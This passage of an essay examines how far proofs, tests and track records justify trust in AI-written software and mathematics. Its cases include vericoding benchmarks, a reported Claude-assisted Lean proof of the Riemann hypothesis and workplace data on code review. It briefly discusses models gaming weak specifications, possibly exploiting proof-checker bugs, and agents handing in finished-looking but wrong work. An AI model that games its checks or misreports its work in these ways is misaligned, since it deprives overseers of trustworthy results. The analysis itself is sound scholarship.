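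Many computer scientists were angry. In a letter published in 1989, ten of them complained that Fetzer had attacked a position nobody held, since everyone in the field knew that proofs were about models of machines. That conceded his main point, and Hoare's sentence at least sounds like the position they said nobody held. The logician Jon Barwise gave a better reply. He agreed that people must not confuse a mathematical model with the thing it represents, but observed that the same gap exists wherever anyone applies mathematics. Engineers who calculate the load on a bridge also rely on a model of steel, and nobody thinks that makes the calculation pointless.

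The proof can still make a conclusion very probable, even though it can't make it certain. If the first step is proved, the program can return the wrong data only if one of the assumptions is false. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 0.1% chance that the kernel accepted an invalid proof, a 1% chance that a fault in Lean's compiler or runtime will affect the result, and a 0.1% chance of a relevant hardware fault. The chance that at least one of these has gone wrong is then at most

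0.1% + 1% + 0.1% = 1.2%.

This holds whether or not the three are independent, unlike the calculations for N-version programming. The numbers are invented, but an assessor can also use the sum to see where more testing would help most. In this example, that is the compiler and runtime.

lean-zip supports both sides to some extent. Fetzer was right that a correct theorem doesn't guarantee a safe program, because the main theorem was true all along and a small file could still make the runtime overflow. CompCert's incomplete description of the PowerPC processor is an even clearer example, since the proof relied on a description of the machine that was wrong. In both cases, though, testers found the faults in the parts that the proofs assumed or left out, which is where Fetzer's opponents would have told them to look. And the runtime is itself a program, so somebody could prove it correct too.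 That proof would rest on assumptions about another compiler and about the processor. Each new proof can make the trusted base smaller, but none can remove it.

Tests don't have this particular gap, because a test on a real computer exercises the program, compiler, runtime and hardware together. Amazon combines tests with proofs for Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what. According to the slides *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), Amazon's engineers prove theorems about a Lean model of Cedar that is about a tenth the size of the Rust program customers use. Every night they compare the model with the Rust program on about 100 million random tests. They release a new version only if the model, proofs and tests are all up to date.

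### How often models can produce proved code

One success with zlib doesn't show how often models can do this. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine models thousands of formal specifications and asked them to write a program for each, with a proof that the program met the specification. On most tasks a model had five attempts and saw the checker's error messages after each failure. The specifications were written in Dafny, Verus and Lean. In Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver fills in much of the proof, while in Lean the author has to supply more of it.

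*AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later compared the languages more fairly, using equivalent specifications of the same 77 textbook algorithms in all three.

| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models, September 2025 | Solved by the best single model, September 2025 | Solved on the 77 algorithms, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dafny | 82% | 68% | 40% |
| Verus | 44% | 31% | 25% |
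| Lean | 27% | 18% | 8% |

The tasks in the last column were different and probably harder, so the lower figures there don't mean that models got worse. On an older set of 782 Dafny programs that needed only a proof, the best model's success rate rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in 2025.

More recent work suggests that these figures understate what models can do. In July 2026, the programmer behind ImperialViolet had several models prove a demanding theorem about part of a decompressor for Zstandard, a newer compression format. One of the theorem's four parts was that every symbol that can occur has exactly one route to each state of the decoder. The models took about 20 minutes and used a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription, although they had to rewrite some of the program to make it easier to reason about. De Moura's slides describe a much larger project, in which Ilya Sergey and Claude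 took 27 working days to produce 39,000 lines of Lean about the safety rules of a programming language. The estimate without AI was five to six months. Neither example gives a success rate, and people are more likely to write about projects that worked.

A low success rate in the table is also less worrying than one on ordinary programming tasks. When a model fails to prove its program, the checker rejects the attempt, so the user knows it failed. The wrong SWE-bench patches were harder to deal with because so many of them passed the tests. For proved code, the success rate mostly determines how much time and money people spend to get a program. Whether the model needed one attempt or fifty, a program that passes deserves the same confidence that it meets its specification, but the proof doesn't show that the specification is right.

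### Proving the wrong thing

Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of the successful programs by hand. About 9% met specifications that were too weak, and another 15% met specifications that were poor translations of the originals. So in roughly a quarter of the sample, the proof was valid but the program might not do what the task's author wanted.

For example, if the bill-splitter's specification required only that the shares add up to the total, a function that charges everything to the first person would satisfy it, and a model could easily prove that. The researchers had blocked cruder forms of cheating, such as using `sorry` or replacing a requirement with one that is always true, but a model that writes a trivial program to meet a weak specification is doing what it was asked.

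Weak specifications are easier to meet, so they are probably also more common among the successes than among all the tasks. Suppose 100 of 1,000 specifications are too weak, and a model meets 90% of the weak ones but only 30% of the others. It then succeeds on 90 weak specifications and 270 sound ones, so weak specifications make up 25% of the successes but only 10% of the tasks.

De Moura writes that a proof, unlike a set of tests, "cannot be gamed". This is true of a proof of a fixed statement, if the checker works, but a model can exploit a weak statement much as it can exploit weak tests. A model that writes both the program and the specification may also build the same misunderstanding into both. De Moura accepts in later slides that someone still has to read the formal statement and confirm that it is what they meant.

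Trying to write a proof can expose a requirement that is impossible to meet, because no program will satisfy it. A missing requirement only makes the proof easier, so people have to look for missing requirements deliberately. They can write a few obviously wrong programs, such as the compressor that changes nothing or the function that charges one person for everything, and check that the specification rules them out. Another method, which De Moura recommends, is to write a slow program simple enough for people to see that it is right, use it as the specification, and have the model prove that its faster program always gives the same answers.

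## The Riemann hypothesis proof: relying on a proof too long to read

A specification is easiest to get right when people settled it long before anyone wrote the proof. Mathematicians have agreed on the statement of the Riemann hypothesis since 1859. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of it that he had found with Claude.

The hypothesis concerns prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, which become rarer as numbers get bigger. A formula proved in 1896 estimates how many primes are below any given number. If the hypothesis is true, the actual count differs from the estimate as little as possible, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

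Alpöge published a four-page note but no ordinary paper. The proof was a Lean library of 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). At 50 lines a page, it would fill about 350,000 pages. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that he warned his summary of them "might make zero sense".

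The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version of about 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking that version a day later, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

### Why a Lean proof is a program

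Alpöge's library is AI-written software in a literal sense, because a proof in Lean is a program. Here is a very small one:

```lean
theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A :=
  fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line states the theorem that, for any two claims *A* and *B*, if *A* and *B* both hold, then *B* and *A* both hold. The second line is a function that takes a pair `h`, consisting of a proof of *A* and a proof of *B*, and returns the two proofs in the opposite order.

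In many programming languages, programmers must declare the types of a function's inputs and output. If a function is declared to return a number but returns text, the compiler rejects it. In Lean, the declared type can be a theorem, and any function of that type is a proof of it. Lean's kernel checks the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in essentially the same way a compiler checks types.

Unlike ordinary software, a proof is useful without being run. `split` is useful only when it runs and divides a bill, but `swap` serves its purpose once the kernel accepts its type. A proof therefore has no operational profile and no failure rate in use. A faulty computer could cause an error in checking a proof, but people can repeat the check on another computer.

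### What people still had to read

Nobody needed to read the 17 million lines, but somebody did need to confirm that they prove the Riemann hypothesis and not some easier statement. Mathlib's version of the hypothesis is short:

```lean
∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
  (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number (a number with two parts, like the coordinates of a point on a map) and returns another. It states that if the function returns zero for *s*, and *s* is not one of the well-understood cases −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the first part of *s* is one half. The zeta function has no value at 1, but functions in Lean must return something for every input, so Mathlib gives it an arbitrary value there. The condition `s ≠ 1` excludes that input.

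Most of the danger is in the word `riemannZeta`. When the first part of *s* is greater than 1, the zeta function is the endless sum

1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

For other inputs the sum doesn't settle on a value, and mathematicians extend the function by other means. Suppose somebody had stated the hypothesis only for inputs where the sum does settle. The function is never zero there, so the statement would be trivially true. Claude could have proved it in a few lines, and every proof checker would have accepted the proof.

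Mathlib avoids this by using a formula that works everywhere. It also contains proofs that the resulting function equals the sum wherever the sum works, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties, so a number theorist can confirm from these two short theorems that the definition is right, without following how it was built.

Alpöge and Claude wrote none of this. Loeffler and Stoll built the theory of these functions in Mathlib and stated the hypothesis there more than a year before anyone proved it. They describe their work in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). Others had also used the definition, including the American Institute of Mathematics, which used it to state the hypothesis in a list of problems written in Lean.

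### What the checkers established

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask about any proof that someone says they have checked in Lean, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. The communities' joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints in full, answers them one by one:

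| Question | Answer for the Riemann hypothesis |
| --- | --- |
| Is the statement right? | It is Mathlib's own, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same export file |
| Does it prove exactly that statement? | Two separate tools matched the theorem to a file that contains only Mathlib's statement |
| Does it exploit a fault in Lean? | The official kernel and several independent checkers accepted the exported proof |

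The export matters because Lean source files can contain code that runs while Lean compiles them, and that code could in principle interfere with the check. The exported file lists only the steps of the proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT rebuilt it on a machine with no network connection and got the same 61.5 billion bytes, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. The main theorems assumed only Lean's three standard axioms.

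The checker nanoda took just under 28 minutes to check the export, and another, con-leche, took only a little over three. A third, lean4lean, stopped on five of the 175,187 files because checking them exceeded a limit on the number of computing steps. It accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if every checker has an unnoticed bug. That is unlikely to happen by accident. But Kumar exploited checkers' bugs on purpose in July, and a model that works for weeks to get a proof accepted could come to do the same without anyone intending it, because it will keep whatever the checkers let through.

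Con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, address this worry better than more ordinary checkers would. Each comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a proof of a false statement, provided standard set theory is consistent. They still have their own trusted base, but an exploit would have to get past programs whose logic has been proved sound.

By 2021, Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian had confirmed the hypothesis numerically for trillions of the zeta function's zeros. That is evidence that the hypothesis is true, but it is almost no evidence about whether Alpöge's proof is valid, since a true statement can have an invalid proof.

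None of these checks depended on Alpöge's word. He wrote in his note that a full written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and news reports repeated the figure, including Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Three days later he said he had been joking, which meant the reports had to change but did not affect the proof.

### Tymoczko and the four-colour theorem

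Mathematicians first argued about this kind of proof in the 1970s. Under the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions that share a border match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of these. They argued by hand that such a map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. They then used a computer to show, for each arrangement, that one could shrink it, colour the smaller map with four colours and extend the colouring to the original. The smallest five-colour map therefore can't contain any of the arrangements, so no map needs five colours.

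The computer worked for more than a thousand hours, and no person could repeat its calculations. In "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through all of it and see that it works. The case for the four-colour theorem instead depends on two claims:

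1. If a certain machine, running a certain program, gives a positive result for every arrangement, then none of them can occur in the smallest five-colour map.
2. The machine did give a positive result for every arrangement.

The second claim is about what happened in an experiment. Tymoczko concluded that people know the theorem partly on empirical grounds, as they know the results of physics.

Tymoczko compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary Martian mathematician. After proving many theorems in the usual way, Simon starts announcing results, saying that the proof is too long to include but that he has verified it himself. The other Martians eventually accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought that appealing to a computer had the same form, although people have much better evidence that computers are reliable.

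Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused what a proof is with how people recognise one. A valid sequence of steps is a proof whether or not anyone can survey it, and a computer is a new way of checking that the steps are valid. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in the same year that the empirical element wasn't new, because a mathematician who does a long calculation on paper also has to assume that they copied each figure correctly and didn't lose concentration.

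The history of the theorem supports Detlefsen and Luker. In 1981, Ulrich Schmidt found an error in the part of the proof that Appel and Haken had checked by hand, and they later repaired it. Human checking also failed to settle the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson's 1998 proof, like Appel and Haken's, depended heavily on computers. According to Xataka, twelve referees spent four years on it and could say only that they were 99% sure it was correct. Hales then spent until 2014 producing a version that a proof assistant could check.

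Tymoczko still seems right that confidence in these theorems depends partly on facts about machines, as Fetzer later argued about programs. But a theorem known partly on empirical grounds can be more certain than one that a few tired people have read. The comparison with Simon fits Claude better than it fits the checkers. If Claude had only reported that it had a proof too long to print, mathematicians would have had little more than "Simon says" to go on. They accepted the result because programs that had no part in finding the proof could check every step.

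### Burge's entitlement

Tyler Burge challenged Tymoczko's conclusion more directly in "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998). He accepted that people learn a computer's answer by looking at a screen, but denied that this makes their warrant empirical. Someone who works through a proof on paper also needs eyesight to read the earlier lines and memory to keep track of them. Eyesight and memory make the reasoning possible, but their reliability isn't one of the proof's premises.

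Burge had argued in 1993 that the same is true when people learn from each other. On his account, a person is entitled to accept an intelligible claim that someone presents as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to. An intelligible message normally comes from a rational source, and a rational source is normally a guide to the truth. The listener doesn't have to work this out or collect evidence about the speaker first. Burge extended the principle to computers because rational people design them to carry out reasoning. A mathematician who accepts a computer's answer can therefore have knowledge whose justification doesn't rest on experience, even though the computer could have been wrong.

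Evidence that the computer was faulty, that its program had a bug or that somebody wanted to deceive its users would be enough to defeat an entitlement of this kind. So would a second program that gave the opposite answer. Suppose a number theorist had accepted a theorem in early July 2026 because Lean's kernel accepted it. On Burge's view, they were entitled to do this without knowing anything about kernels. After reading about the Collatz "disproof", they would need a further reason to accept the theorem, such as a check with the repaired kernel or with con-leche.

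In this way, anyone who has followed the checks on the Riemann hypothesis proof has more than entitlement, and can state their reasons, many of which are empirical. Burge's account is more useful for the many more people who will only read that the hypothesis is proved, because it explains how they can be justified in believing it without knowing what a kernel is.

Burge's argument gives less support to someone who accepts a model's unchecked claim. Burge treats an intelligible message as a sign of a rational source, which was a fair assumption about the computers of 1998. But language models write just as intelligibly when they are wrong. Anyone who knows this has a reason to doubt a model's statement that a proof or program is correct, and needs some other reason to accept it.

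### Whether a community has to read the proof

In "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979), the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people who hoped to prove programs correct had misunderstood why anyone believes theorems. A proof on paper is seldom complete, and referees miss mistakes. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal gap. On their account, a theorem becomes believable after publication, as mathematicians explain it to each other, find simpler proofs, generalise it and use it in other work, which gives them many chances to find an error.

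Proofs about programs get none of this attention because they are long and dull. "Nobody is going to run into a friend's office with a program verification," they wrote. They thought machine checking wouldn't help much either, since users would receive only the word "VERIFIED" and have nothing to discuss.

One of their examples suggests that they underrated proof checkers. An American and a Japanese group of topologists announced contradictory results about the same mathematical object. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. A third group then sided with the Americans, but nobody could say where the Japanese proof went wrong. If both groups had written their proofs in a language like Lean, a checker would have rejected at least one of them and shown the step at which it failed.

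The Riemann hypothesis proof also got much of the attention that De Millo and colleagues had in mind. Within ten days, people had produced two shorter versions and several long explanations, and the company Axiom Math had announced an extension that reused the method for a broader family of functions, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. The extension still assumed three outside results, so somebody had to read the new statements of these results in the code and confirm that they were correctly stated.

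This happened because the hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics. One blogger and an agent looked at lean-zip, and people discussed it on Hacker News, which is more attention than most programs get.

Shortening the proof made it easier to check. At 50 lines a page, the compact version would fill about 1,500 pages, which a determined team could read. It must pass the same checks as the original, so they would catch any mistake made in shortening it. The shortening is also some evidence that the proof doesn't exploit a bug in the checker, because an exploit would have had to keep working after the rewriting, though Claude helped write both versions and might have preserved it. But mathematicians usually simplify a proof because they have understood it better, and here a model removed more than 99% of the lines before any person had understood the whole argument.

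### Knowing that and understanding why

A correct proof can show that a result is true without showing why. One person can prove that the whole numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 by adding them one at a time. Another notices that 1 + 100, 2 + 99, 3 + 98 and so on make 50 pairs, each worth 101. Both know the total, but only the second person sees why it is 5,050 and can work out the total for the numbers up to 1,000 without adding them one at a time.

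Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto wrote that Alpöge's proof was "exceedingly likely to be correct" but that no human understood it yet. James Maynard of Oxford was 98 or 99% certain of the proof before anyone outside the team had reported confirming the statement, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*. The article points out that a proof used to both convince and explain, because people could check it only by following its reasoning. Maynard also found the result "slightly unsatisfying", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026).

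Rubinstein, with help from several AI models, has begun to explain the proof and has set out its main argument in 15 steps. The argument constructs mathematical objects that must be divisible by a great deal but can't be very large. The conflict between these requirements eventually produces the one half in the hypothesis. In the simplest case of such a conflict, a whole number from 0 to 999 that is divisible by 1,000 can only be 0. Rubinstein's account had reached 265 pages by November 22 but still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. Two other explanations run to 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI did much of the work on both, and no independent person had fully reviewed either by the end of the month.

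How much the missing understanding matters depends on what people want from the theorem. Large parts of number theory, and some results in computing, assume a generalised form of the hypothesis, which the library also proves. People who rely on those results need to know only that the assumption is true. Mathematicians who want to prove further theorems also need the ideas in the proof, just as Naur's programmers needed the theory of the compiler to extend it.

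The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, is in no hurry to decide whether to award the prize. In a statement of December 4, which NewsNowGR's *Ενημέρωση για τα Προβλήματα της Χιλιετίας* (2026) prints in Greek, the institute says that the principles behind its rules concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding.

### Programs with less settled specifications

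Another objection from De Millo and colleagues has held up better than their doubts about checkers. They argued that a proof that a program meets its specification is valuable only if people derived the program and the specification independently. In real projects, when a program fails, its developers change either the program or the specification to fit the other, until each reflects the other's mistakes.

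The Riemann hypothesis meets their condition about as well as any statement could. Riemann stated it in 1859, and Loeffler and Stoll wrote it in Lean without knowing what a proof would look like, so nobody could quietly weaken it when the proof got difficult. Specifications for ordinary software rarely meet the condition this well. A household and a lender disagree about what `split` should do with the leftover cent, the C standard is hundreds of pages long, and the same model often writes a program and its specification at about the same time. Bursuc and colleagues' sample is probably a better guide to everyday work. About a quarter of the proved programs in it met specifications that were weak or badly translated.

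Software specifications also change. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis won't, so mathematicians can take as long as they like to understand why it is true, but the owner of a payment system may need a new feature next month. A model can write a new proof for the new version, but somebody still has to decide what that version should do and notice when the change conflicts with something nobody wrote down.

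Some of the practices that worked in November would be easy to copy, such as running several checkers on an exported proof. If con-leche can check 17 million lines in about three minutes, few programs will have proofs that take too long to check. It is harder to have experts examine the statement for a year or more before anyone relies on it. That can be worth the effort when very many programs need the same component and people can say briefly what it must do, as with sorting, compression or encryption, because one well-examined statement then serves all of them.

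## Computational reliabilism: the view that a good record is enough

Very few programs will ever have a machine-checked proof, let alone a specification that experts have examined for a year. People rely on most software because it has worked so far, or because other software from the same source has. Some philosophers think such a record can be enough to justify relying on it. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) called this view computational reliabilism and defended it for computer simulations, the programs scientists use to predict how an epidemic or a climate will behave.

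### Believing a result without checking the steps

Durán and Formanek hold that a researcher's belief about a result is justified if it comes from a reliable simulation, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They were answering a sceptic who starts from Humphreys's definition of opacity, and they reject the requirement that people check every step before believing a result. A large simulation carries out far more steps than anyone could survey, in Tymoczko's sense, so that requirement would leave nobody justified in believing a weather forecast.

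They illustrate this with Goldman's example of an espresso machine. An unreliable machine can make one good cup by luck, but that gives little reason to expect another. If the machine is reliable, the next cup will probably be good too.

Goldman's theory doesn't require anyone to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek thought this didn't fit science, where researchers work hard to show that their methods can be trusted. On their view, a researcher can justifiably believe a simulation's result without checking every step, but must have reasons to think the simulation is reliable. The bookkeeper who was never told about the proof for the accounting package wouldn't meet this requirement. The reasons may depend on other methods that need reasons of their own, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where the chain ends.

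### Four sources of reliability

Durán and Formanek list four kinds of evidence that a simulation is reliable, beginning with verification and validation. Verification shows that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation shows that the equations describe the world well enough for the purpose. Suppose a water company has an AI model write a program that predicts a reservoir's level from the rainfall. Engineers could verify it on a case they can solve by hand, such as a rectangular tank filling at a constant rate. They could validate it by entering last year's rainfall and comparing the predictions with the recorded levels. If the equations left out evaporation, the program might pass the first check and fail the second.

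Robustness analysis compares several models that make different assumptions. If they all give the same result, that result is less likely to come from one model's simplifications. Marco Ajelli and colleagues did this with two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people, and the other treated everyone in a local population as equally likely to meet. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the second predicted that 5 to 10% more people would catch the disease. The timing therefore seems more dependable than the size. But both simulations started from the same initial conditions, so their agreement is no evidence that those conditions were right. Similarly, agreement between Knight and Leveson's programs was no evidence against the mistakes they shared.

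The third kind is a history of successes and failures. Engineers who build a network can draw on many earlier networks, including the ones that didn't work. Durán and Formanek warn that a method with a good history in one field may be unreliable in another. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, whose engineers reused navigation software that had worked on Ariane 4. The software stored a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity as a 16-bit signed integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 flew differently, so the number grew too large, and the rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch.

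The last is expert knowledge. Experts choose a simulation's assumptions and judge which results are plausible. If the reservoir program predicts that the water will rise by ten metres in a dry week, an engineer will look for a mistake. Durán and Formanek consider expertise fairly weak evidence on its own, because experts can be idiosyncratic. They give it more weight in climate science, where validation data are scarce.

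The four kinds of evidence come with no way to measure how much reliability each provides. Like the file for a piece of flight-control software, they can show that people have taken the right precautions, but not how often the program will still be wrong.

### An accurate system that Durán rejects

In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) extends the theory to algorithms in general, including machine learning, and now groups the evidence into three types: how well the algorithm performs technically, how well it incorporates sound science, and how it fares when scientific communities debate its results and try to replicate them. Failures count as evidence too. Therac-25, a 1980s radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses. Its makers had tested the software too little, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no independent mechanism to stop the beam.

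Durán's most useful example is a neural network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to tell from ID photographs whether people were criminals. Its accuracy was about 95%. To check that it hadn't merely memorised the photographs, they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%.

Durán nevertheless denies that the network's output would justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal. Whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, which a face doesn't reveal. Researchers can also get high accuracy by choosing convenient data. Durán writes that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record", because it concerns an algorithm's tendency to give true results across an appropriate range of cases.

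The theory is therefore more demanding than its name suggests, and the same caution applies to coding models. A record of passing tests doesn't establish that a model's programs are correct. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified, about a fifth of the patches that had passed the original tests failed the stronger ones.

### A record of many programs

A scientist usually runs the same simulation many times, so its past results are evidence about the same program that will produce the next result. A program that an AI model has just written has no such record, and the model's own record concerns other programs.

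Suppose a model writes correct functions 99% of the time. If a thousand households each ask it for their own bill-splitter, about ten will get a faulty one. If they all share one app whose bill-splitter the model wrote, there is a 1% chance that all thousand have a faulty one, and otherwise none do. The average number of affected households is ten in both cases, but the app's owner is taking a small risk of a much bigger failure. The 99% rate doesn't mean that the app will split 99% of bills correctly, because a correct function will split them all correctly and a faulty one might get most of them wrong.

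Schmidt and Blatt argue that the level of reliability required should therefore depend on the consequences of an error. Their minimum is more true beliefs than false ones, but in many cases they expect a much higher proportion of true beliefs. A 99% chance that a function is correct may be acceptable for an app that divides the cost of pizza, but not for software that controls a radiotherapy machine.

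Schmidt and Blatt also point out that the same output can be reliable evidence for one person and not for another. If a robot's screen shows "door, 100%", a developer who knows the robot's weaknesses will treat this cautiously, but a new user may take it as certain. Similarly, when a coding agent reports that all tests passed, an experienced programmer will want to know who wrote the tests.

### The generality problem

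Any success rate is a rate for some class of tasks, and every program belongs to many classes. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Reliabilism says that a belief is justified when it comes from a reliable process, but different descriptions of the same process can have very different success rates, so reliabilists have to say which description counts. Goldman noticed the problem in 1979, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman developed it into a detailed objection to reliabilism in 1998.

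In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gave success rates for the coding agents that the company's researchers use. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article about the same figures, adds two more kinds of work:

| Class of tasks | Estimated share that agents completed on their own |
| --- | --- |
| Tasks that would take a person two to four hours | 46% |
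| Tasks that would take a person four to eight hours | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs models for users (inference and serving) | 25% |

Suppose a researcher asks an agent for a program that distributes users' requests among several copies of a model. A person would need about three hours to write it. The program has a 46% chance of being right if we classify it as a three-hour task and a 25% chance if we classify it as model-serving code, and both classifications are correct.

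The rate for serving code that takes two to four hours could be different again. Suppose 60 of 100 serving tasks took longer than that, and agents succeeded on 9 of those and 16 of the other 40. The overall rate would be 25%, but the rate for the shorter tasks would be 40%. The researcher could then narrow the class further, to programs in the same language, for the same codebase, by the same version of the model. Each step makes the earlier tasks more relevant but leaves fewer of them. Eventually the class contains only this program, whose success rate is either 0 or 100%, and nobody can find out which without examining it.

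Hans Reichenbach, who faced a similar problem in probability theory, recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. This advice is sensible but doesn't settle the choice between three-hour tasks and serving code, because neither class contains the other. Durán's "appropriate range of cases" leaves the choice open too. Durán quotes the philosopher Buijsman as saying that any answer requires a method for choosing the range over which to measure reliability.

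A cautious researcher could use the lower rate, but the choice of class matters less once there is evidence about the program itself. Suppose that correct programs always pass a set of tests and faulty ones pass 20% of the time. By the same calculation as for Claude's C compiler, passing raises the probability that the program is correct from 46% to 81%, or from 25% to 63% if we start with the lower rate. If the program also passes a second, independent set of equal quality, the figures become 96% and 89%, which narrows the gap between them from the original 21 points to 7.

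### What the rates measure

OpenAI's figures also depend on who chose the tasks and what counted as success. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), the company warned that part of the rise since March may reflect changes in what researchers delegate. If researchers learn which tasks suit the agents, the rate can rise even if the agents stay the same. This doesn't matter for someone who delegates the same way, but a newcomer who gives the agents everything should expect a lower rate.

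A user needs to know what share of finished-looking programs are correct, which the share of tasks completed also doesn't measure. Suppose agents get 25 of 100 serving tasks right and openly give up on 50. The remaining 25 look finished but are wrong, so a program that looks finished has a 50% chance of being correct. If the agents never gave up but still got only 25 right, the chance would be 25%. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* reports that some apparently finished work at OpenAI contained mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

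An agent's good record is sometimes due partly to the people who worked with it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that in OpenAI's earlier figures, for January to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Those successes are evidence of how well agents work with OpenAI's researchers, but weaker evidence of how well an agent would work for someone who wouldn't notice that it needed help.

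Benchmarks avoid some of these problems, because every model gets the same tasks and a computer marks the results. But Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this favours clear-cut tasks, and that agents do much worse on the messier work inside companies. A benchmark score is good evidence about programs with precise written requirements.

### A company that doubled its output

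*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest record from a workplace. It studies 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. The average developer's monthly output rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

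If the extra code had been much worse, the company would probably have had to undo more of it. He and colleagues counted reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests at the end than at the beginning. Reverts per developer rose to an estimated 1.4 times their earlier level, but pull requests per developer rose more, to 1.8 times.

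A reliabilist can reasonably count this as evidence for the company's way of working. It doesn't show that the code had no more faults than before, because developers revert a change only if they notice a problem and decide that undoing the change is the best fix. If the bill-splitter loses a cent, its owner will probably correct the line and keep the rest of the change. Bug fixes per developer rose faster than pull requests in general, to an estimated 2.6 times their earlier level. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the additional fixes repaired old faults or new ones made by AI. But they found that over the one or two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

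The revert share also falls slightly when the number of changes grows. Suppose developers undo 2% of their changes, each a month after making it. If they make 1,000 changes in one month and 1,100 in the next, the second month will have 20 reverts, which is 1.8% of its changes, even though the code is no better. Some faults never lead to a revert because nobody notices them, such as a secret password in a login program, which could stay there for years.

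Human review at the company also declined. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. So the process that produced the record kept changing, and some of the early successes came from a process with much more human review. Reviewers may also have missed more faults, which would lower the number of reverts.

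Reviewing has declined at other organisations too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. It found that people formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use, and that the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, reviewers were writing far fewer comments per thousand lines than in early 2024, even on changes without detectable AI use.

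He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they can't rule out slower or less visible harms. The company was also unusually favourable to AI, with many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools.

### Comparing AI-written and human-written code

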